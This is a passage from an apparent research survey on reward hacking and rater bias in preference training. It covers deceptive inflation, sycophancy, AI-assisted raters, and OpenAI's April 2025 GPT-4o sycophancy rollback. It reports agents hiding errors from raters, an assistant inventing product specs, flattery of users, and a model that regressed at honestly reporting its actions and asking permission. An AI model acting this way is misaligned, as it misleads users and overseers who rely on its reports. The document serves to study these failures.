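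*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers say they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model on purpose. They consider this realistic because raters with limited time can't check long texts either. This fairly describes some rating work, but it narrows the finding. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to mislead people when its reward source can't check the facts. It is weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces the same behavior when the reward source can check them.

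*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. Preference training raised the share of responses with the evaluators' top rating to over 80%, but it also increased all four types of misleading language that the researchers tracked in a shopping task.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also go wrong because the policy's work happens out of their sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file, and has to guess the events $s$ behind it. The rater's score is the average value of the possible events, weighted by how likely the rater thinks they are:

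$$\hat G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

$G(s)$ is the true value of the events, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the rater's belief. The bias is the difference between $\hat G(o)$ and $G(s)$.

For example, suppose an agent tries to install a piece of software and fails. The failure is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. If the log shows the error, the rater gives it −5. If the agent hides the error, the log shows nothing wrong, and a rater who sees a 20% chance of a hidden failure gives it −1. Hiding the error raises the score by four points, even though the installation still failed. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

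They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to look good. An agent might fill the log with details nobody wants to read, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. They prove that if training on such ratings produces a policy that is not the best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same log.

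A developer who knew exactly what raters saw and believed could correct for some of this. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of all the rater's beliefs, and a change $G'$ to the values $G$ satisfies $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, then $G$ and $G + G'$ lead to identical choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. In four small tests where ordinary training failed, training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to write down and vary from person to person.

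### Sycophancy

Agreement with the user is a well-studied case of rater bias. Shapira and colleagues work out when it enters the reward. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief ($y_1$) and one that corrects it ($y_0$) matter, and the deciding quantity is their average log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt. If the reward model can match the raters' preferences exactly, it favours agreement on average when $B(x)$ is positive. $B(x)$ can be negative even if most raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few agreeing answers that raters firmly reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Then $B(x)$ is about −0.1, so the reward favours correction.

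Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

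They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with the user. If the persuasive answer in the worked example scores higher because it agrees with the user, this penalty is 0.4, which makes the two answers score the same. The persuasive answer's share then stays at 10%, but the honest answer should score 0.8 higher. Applying the penalty also requires a detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes.

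### When fresh labels do help

Fresh labels entrench an exploit only if the raters' bias is larger than the difference in quality, the raters share that bias, and it persists from one round to the next. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) says of sycophancy that "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem", which is too strong as a general rule.

In the worked example, raters favour the wrong answer only if their bias exceeds 0.8. If the bias were 0.6, they would see the wrong answer as worth 0.8 and prefer it 45% of the time. New labels would then still push the policy towards honesty, but the honest answer would lead by 0.2 instead of 0.8. The prompts on which reward models favoured correction may include many such cases.

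*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses how stress or tiring work might affect raters. These effects average out if they are independent and centred on the raters' usual judgement, but not if they push most judgements in one direction. The paper proposes tests for this but has no data of its own. Even without a common direction, correlated errors make extra raters less useful. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, averaging 100 raters reduces noise only about as much as averaging nine raters with independent errors.

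*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which people fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, with about five ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If the mistakes had been independent and all sentences equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting therefore removed less than half of the error it should have, which suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

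Raters can also improve with practice. Those in the DeepMind study did, so a later round of labels would have contained fewer of their early mistakes. Practice may not help if the policy's mistakes become harder to spot, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, unless raters find out which of their judgements were wrong. A developer can also change the raters or their instructions.

### AI assistance for raters

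An assistant that points out flaws could reduce the bias directly, but raters may adopt its errors. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

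Showing raters the evidence the AI had found, without its conclusions, raised this to 91.3%. When raters also saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained experience, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. Jain and colleagues describe earlier results on assistance as mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in code, beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debates between models have helped judges only when the debaters knew something the judges did not.

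A larger study found that assistance made people worse at catching the assistant's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of items, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so taking the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

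The researchers tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items (62.5% without help) | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
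| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose, but the raters' ability to correct Gemini fell by about two-fifths. Raters also caught fewer of the detailed unsafe plans with either kind of help. These are comparisons between groups, and the researchers do not claim that assistance caused the differences. If it did, assistance replaces part of the raters' bias with the assistant's. That could help when the policy exploits human weaknesses, but it could hurt when the assistant and the policy tend to miss similar problems. In this study, the two AI models' errors overlapped with each other more than with people's. Shi and colleagues also tried choosing automatically between human and AI answers, but on average this did no better than always using the more accurate of the two.

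### Waiting for the outcome

Raters are harder to fool once they know how a piece of advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared the assistants' service. When it judged the service immediately, training raised satisfaction but pushed the real value of the purchases below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

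The researchers then showed the simulated customer what it would have received, and only afterwards asked for its rating. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together. The method works because the assistant's claims can change what a customer expects but not what the product does. Most of the evidence comes from simulated customers, although a study with real people also favoured the new method.

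Raters can favour the honest answer overall even if they see only some of the outcomes. In the worked example, they prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time when persuaded and 31% of the time when they know its true quality. If they learned the outcome in just over a third of comparisons, they would choose the honest answer more often than the wrong one. Lang and colleagues suggest a similar mixture of expensive, fully informed judgements and cheap, partial ones.

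Real outcomes can take a long time. If a buyer takes a week to become dissatisfied with a purchase, the policy trains for about 1,000 more steps before the corrected label is available. Simulation avoids this delay, but only for tasks whose consequences a model can predict without relying on the policy's description of them.

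## Changing human raters and their instructions

If raters share a bias, new labels from the same people under the same instructions will repeat it. Developers can rewrite the instructions, test and retrain the raters, replace them, give them more time and better tools, or correct their votes statistically. These changes work best on model habits that someone can describe and measure, such as writing long answers. They work less well on confident errors, which raters often miss, and on flattery, which raters may like.

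| Change | Exploits it can reduce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the guidelines | Length, formatting and flattery, once someone has described them | Errors that raters can't recognise |
| Testing and training raters | Exploits that rely on careless reading | Biases that the people setting the test share |
| Using experts | Confident errors in their own field | Questions on which experts disagree |
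| Rotating the pool | Appeals to a few raters' personal tastes | Tastes that most people share |
| Adding time and tools | Confident claims that a rater can look up | Flattery, and errors in the tools |
| Correcting votes statistically | Length, formatting and cheerful tone | False claims and any feature nobody measures |

### Screening and guidelines for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, for which the researchers looked for an average score of 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural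 groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

A test like this can remove careless raters. It also favours people who share the researchers' tastes, so if the researchers overrate long answers, candidates who do the same will score better.

The contractors who passed agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same suppliers, hired without screening, agreed on 77.3%. High agreement doesn't mean that labels are accurate, since raters who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of rater reliability, also objects that these percentages include agreement by chance. A simple correction is

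$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from guessing. If guessing gives 50%, the two groups score about 0.45 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review recommends a more elaborate statistic for a changing group of raters who rank several answers, but the simple version shows how much of the raw figure could be luck.

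OpenAI revised the guidelines throughout the project. Staff clarified confusing instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because raters had to guess how someone might use it. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group. Raters can answer narrower questions more consistently, but they don't record harms that the questions leave out.

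OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but to reverse that order in the final evaluation. A helpful answer with an invented detail could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation. New guidelines can remove this kind of conflict if raters notice the invented detail.

### Different readings of the same word

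Raters can follow the same guideline faithfully and still apply different standards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If many raters take it to mean emotionally supportive, a warm answer that agrees with the user will often beat a plain correction. A guideline can address this by requiring raters to prefer the correction even when the other answer is kinder.

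Asking raters the same question twice can identify those who have no stable opinion and answer only because the task requires it. It won't reveal that raters define terms differently, because each may apply a private definition consistently. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Deciding whose ratings to keep can therefore change a reward substantially. The result doesn't establish that the remaining ratings were more accurate, and a rater who consistently prefers flattery would pass every consistency check.

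### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

Experts should catch confident mistakes that lay raters miss, but they may not agree on what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models wrote to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used a detailed rubric with eight five-point scales. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and rating practice examples together.

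The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the raters. Values below 0.40 count as poor and values of 0.75 or more as excellent.

| Scale | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
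| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

All eight scales had poor reliability with a single rater, though active listening had the best. Raters disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where mistakes can be most dangerous.

Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the boundaries scale, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, reserving high scores for answers that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another, more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. Both positions are defensible, but they create different rewards. A policy trained on the stricter ratings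 could score well by adding the same reminder to every answer, much as Anthropic's model learned to add disclaimers.

More raters would make the average steadier. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the boundaries score would need about 32 similar psychiatrists to reach 0.75. But the average would still be a compromise between incompatible standards, and a different mix of psychiatrists would change it.

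These figures probably overstate the problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because a strict rater and a lenient one can give different scores and still prefer the same answer. But the stricter psychiatrist's boundary scores would tie in about 85% of random pairs, and so would show almost no preference. The three psychiatrists also differed in how they related one quality to another. Empathy and boundary scores were strongly correlated for one psychiatrist (0.90) but almost unrelated for another (0.05).

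Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because it might only pressure experts to conform. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, gives some reason to think experts can agree. Practising clinicians who used its rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Its developers had cut the number of questions and arranged them so that each answer determines which question comes next. The two studies used different conversations and statistics, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference in agreement. But a team can reasonably try narrower questions before concluding that its experts can't agree.

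When disagreement persists, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they rate, and that developers keep ratings from different approaches separate. They also suggest measuring agreement on each scale before averaging its ratings. A developer could then, for example, use experts' ratings of correctness without training on an average of their views about disclaimers.

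### Time, tools and raters who use AI

Extra time and a search tool help most when an answer contains a claim that raters can check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling preference data. Language models that followed human guidance and could look things up agreed most closely with a trusted set of human labels, ahead of people alone and models alone. Their advantage over unaided people was greatest on objective tasks. The language models also had strong biases that differed from one model to another, so the choice of model matters.

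Some raters use AI without permission. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors to improve its models and that several used AI in their work and lost their jobs for doing so. When a rater uses AI to choose a label, the label comes from a model judge that nobody chose or validated, and a policy that has learned to score well with that judge receives more reward.

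The best measurement of how often raters use AI to do their work comes from paid participants in online research, whose work resembles rating. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions. About 68% of these workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, had used AI on a study at least once, but they used it in only 1% of submissions. Five percent of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If all workers had made the same number of submissions, that 5% would have used AI in about 13% of theirs, and the rest in about 0.4%.

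Researchers almost always paid for the assisted work, even when they had prohibited AI. Half of that work was bounded responses, such as choices from fixed options, which the platform's AI detector did not cover. Preference comparisons are also choices of this kind, so text detectors would miss AI use there too. An accuracy test might also miss it, because a model often picks the right answer. Test pairs that popular models are known to get wrong would work better. A team should add up the results for each rater, since a few people may do most of the copying.

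### Correcting votes for style

Developers can also leave the raters alone and adjust for a known bias afterwards. Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by the visitors' votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the ranking:

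$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_s$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $s$, $\gamma_s$ is that feature's effect on votes, and $\ell$ is an answer's length. The other features count headings, bold text and lists. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

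Suppose model A's answers are three times as long as model B's, so $z_{\text{length}}$ is 0.5, and A wins 60% of the votes between them. If $\gamma_{\text{length}}$ is 1, length adds 0.5 to A's log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so A's strength is 0.09 below B's. A would win about 48% of votes if their answers were equally long.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

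Arena later added emoji counts and tone to its correction, using a language model to sort tone into five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A single coefficient for tone can therefore be wrong for some kinds of prompt.

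Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes further revisions. In August 2025, the site stopped applying style control by default to its search ranking because style affected search votes differently. The next month, it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In March 2026, it started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, which introduced biases toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias before counting these votes in May. Any change to how a team collects preferences could have similar side effects.

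A reward model could use the same method by including the style terms while it learns from comparisons and leaving them out when it scores the policy's outputs. Extra length alone would then not raise the score. However, the method can also underrate good answers. Li and colleagues warn that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the two effects. The method also wouldn't detect a false claim in a short, plainly formatted answer. Once length no longer raises the score, a policy may start exploiting a feature that nobody has measured.

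### Rotating the pool

No published study appears to have replaced a group of raters partway through a training run and measured the effect on an exploit. The nearest evidence comes from InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6%.

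That small gap suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences the groups shared. Rotating among similar raters would then do little damage, but it also wouldn't do much to stop models from earning reward through length or flattery. A new pool can correct an exploit only if its raters judge that exploit differently, and raters who differ that much will probably differ in other ways too.

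On the same answers, the most lenient of the psychiatrists gave an average rating of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64. Replacing the most lenient with the strictest would lower the average on a progress chart by about half a point, even if the policy stayed the same. To correct for this, the old and new raters can both rate a shared set of saved outputs before the old ones leave.

Companies do not always leave time for that. In September 2025, xAI cut at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The company was replacing generalists with specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, and planned to expand the specialist group tenfold. The dismissed workers lost access to company systems immediately, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off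 500 Employees* (2025), so xAI lost anything they had learned about Grok's recurring faults that nobody had written down.

Raters' standards can also shift without any rotation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, secretly repeated 80 items for each of two annotators. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on another day. This is a tiny study of a matter of taste, but its design is useful for preference data. Because the items came in random order, the drift affected all groups alike and barely distorted comparisons between them. A team can protect its comparisons in the same way by mixing old and new policies' outputs in every rating session.

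Finding the cause of such drift is harder. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually lack records of breaks, workload and what raters saw earlier. They also suggest that workers who move from reviewing harmful content to ranking preferences could carry the strain with them, and that rotation within one supplier would not fix this.

### Relabelling old data

Revising the instructions for raters doesn't change the labels a team has already collected. Suppose a team has 100,000 comparisons between a long and a short answer, and raters chose the long one 60% of the time. Under the revised instructions, raters choose it 40% of the time. After 10,000 new comparisons, the long answer is still the chosen one in 58% of the combined data. The team would need 100,000 new comparisons to bring that figure down to 50%.

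Discarding the old data would remove the bias at once, but it would also remove comparisons that teach the reward model to reject earlier exploits. Relabelling some of it is often a better compromise. To correct a length bias, for example, the team could start with pairs in which a much longer answer won. The team can only choose pairs this way if it has identified the bias.

Old labels may also lack information that the new guidelines require. OpenAI changed the extra questions it asked raters during the InstructGPT project, so some prompts are missing answers to some questions. Storing the guideline version, date and an anonymous rater code with every label would let a team find the affected data later.

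### Turnaround

A team can detect a bias towards length or formatting automatically from votes it already has. Flattery and confident errors take longer to detect because a person has to recognise them, and raters who missed them once may miss them again.

How long a fix takes depends on the method. Rewriting a guideline may take an hour, and the psychiatrists' joint training took 90 minutes, but published studies rarely report how long raters need before they apply new rules reliably. Hiring a new pool of raters takes even longer. After either change, collecting new comparisons usually takes about another week. A statistical correction avoids this wait by reusing existing votes.

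A team can check fairly quickly whether a new guideline reduces length bias. If raters chose the longer answer in 60% of 400 comparisons before the guideline and in 50% of 400 after it, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At three minutes each, the new comparisons take 20 hours of work, or two hours for ten raters. Checking whether raters now catch false claims takes longer, because the team needs test answers whose errors it has already verified.

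Developers then have to retrain the reward model, which took Bukharin and colleagues four hours. At that speed, a statistical correction could reach a paused run the same day, while a change that needs new human labels would take a week or more.

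## The April 2025 GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Part of the training reward came from votes by ChatGPT users. These votes probably made the reward worse, even though they were recent and came from real use.

### The rollout and the rollback

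According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

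The restored version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Unlike Anthropic in its rollback during training, OpenAI had no clean checkpoint that it was willing to use.

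### The reward mix

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not describe the primary signal or say how much weight each signal had.

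An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes could combine badly. Let $P$ be an answer's score under the primary signal, $U$ its score from users' votes, and $w$ the share of the reward that comes from votes:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.6 on $P$ but loses by 0.6 on $U$, so it leads by $0.6(1-2w)$. If votes make up 30% of the reward ($w = 0.3$), that lead is 0.24. If another change to training also gives the flattering answer an extra 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.06 and training favours it. With that change but without the votes, the frank answer would still lead by 0.3.

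OpenAI had tested the update's changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. In what it called an "early assessment", it wrote that the changes "may have played a part" in combination and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions an experiment that removed one change at a time, which would help separate the changes' effects.

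It is also unclear how new the use of votes in training was. OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes votes as a regular part of training and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls them an additional signal introduced by the update. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the votes this way before, after collecting them for years.

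### Why the checks missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to follow progress.

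Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on a test for sycophancy, while its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the existing one on a small number of users, who liked the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the positive results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

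Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before launch and needed a rule for acting on the warning more than another way to detect sycophancy.

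### Evaluations that share the bias of the reward

A test is useful only if good and bad updates tend to get different results. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an update is bad after it passes:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}$$

Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic. If an independent test passes 90% of good updates and 20% of sycophantic ones, an update that passes has about a 2% chance of being sycophantic, down from 10%. An A/B test based on users' approval might pass 90% of good updates but 95% of sycophantic ones, because users enjoy flattery. An update that passes this test has a 10.5% chance of being sycophantic, slightly higher than before the test. As with raters, adding more users would reduce the noise but not the bias.

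Now suppose expert testers express unease about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of good ones. Their unease would raise the chance that this update is sycophantic from 10.5% to 32%, even after the successful A/B test. These figures are invented, but they show why a vague doubt from an independent source can matter more than a precise result from a test that shares the reward's bias.

OpenAI's A/B tests used votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The votes were a poor check on the update because it had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. Usage was no better, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back to HH daily. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heaviest users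 had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the correlation makes frequent use a doubtful measure of benefit.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This could help detect flattery that users tire of or advice they come to regret, but not flattery that harms users who continue to enjoy it.

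### Whether the policy outpaced its reward

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators, which fits the definition of reward hacking. But this doesn't imply that the policy had moved beyond the outputs that its reward source judged correctly.

The vote signal still seems to have predicted short-term approval, since users in the A/B test liked the new, more flattering answers. If the signal had been trained on old answers and scored the new ones too highly, those users should have disliked them. The problem was that the update gave more weight to approval, which is not the same as quality. Collecting votes more often would have reproduced the same preference for flattery.

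Many vocal users hated HH as soon as everyone had it. But a test can show higher average approval even if a minority strongly objects, and flattery that pleases someone once may irritate them after several days.

Sycophancy had also been growing before April. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and GG was already too agreeable. The primary signal may therefore have become less effective against sycophancy before OpenAI added the votes, though neither post gives measurements to confirm this. The best-supported reading is that OpenAI's reward update strengthened an existing fault.

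Developers could screen a proposed signal before they train on it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a judge is to make a policy sycophantic if the judge gives too much weight to a particular value. The model also explains how the value could cause this. The prompt is applied to one value at a time, so developers would still have to test how several signals behave together.

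### Training and measurement after the rollback

OpenAI changed the reward itself for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and included that score in the training reward. The table gives the results on a fixed set of prompts.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
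| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests on live traffic, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

These are large improvements, but the evaluation may have the same bias as the new reward. If similar graders scored the answers in training and in testing, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler forms. OpenAI did not report whether it used a separate grader. Outside evidence suggests at least part of the improvement is real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. An MIT lab also found it significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but neither test measured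 sycophancy in general.

Many users disliked the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that they complained GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had built with GPT-4o, and that OpenAI brought the older model back for paying users. It also notes that in October the company promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked. OpenAI had meanwhile made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

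The commercial pressure remained after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Launch decisions after the rollback

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good or the evidence was only qualitative. Its record of keeping that promise is mixed.

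By November 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests also measured undesirable answers in sensitive conversations. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that these measurements have wide error bars because such answers are rare and the tests are small. For example, if undesirable answers made up one in 1,000 replies from the old model and were 20% more common in the new one, a standard statistical test would need about 430,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

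Both GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse than their predecessors on fixed tests of emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). On live traffic, the reasoning model clearly improved, while the fast one seemed to get worse, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released both and continued to investigate. It reports that scores on a later emotional reliance test rose from 0.945 for the fast GPT-5.1 model to 0.992 for its GPT-5.3 successor. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can flatter someone without making them dependent on it.

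In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting. The decision fits the 2025 promise, though deception and unauthorised actions by an agent may worry a company more than flattery does.

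OpenAI also moved some checks earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. The company introduced them because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so they are not a direct response to the GPT-4o episode.

### Turnaround

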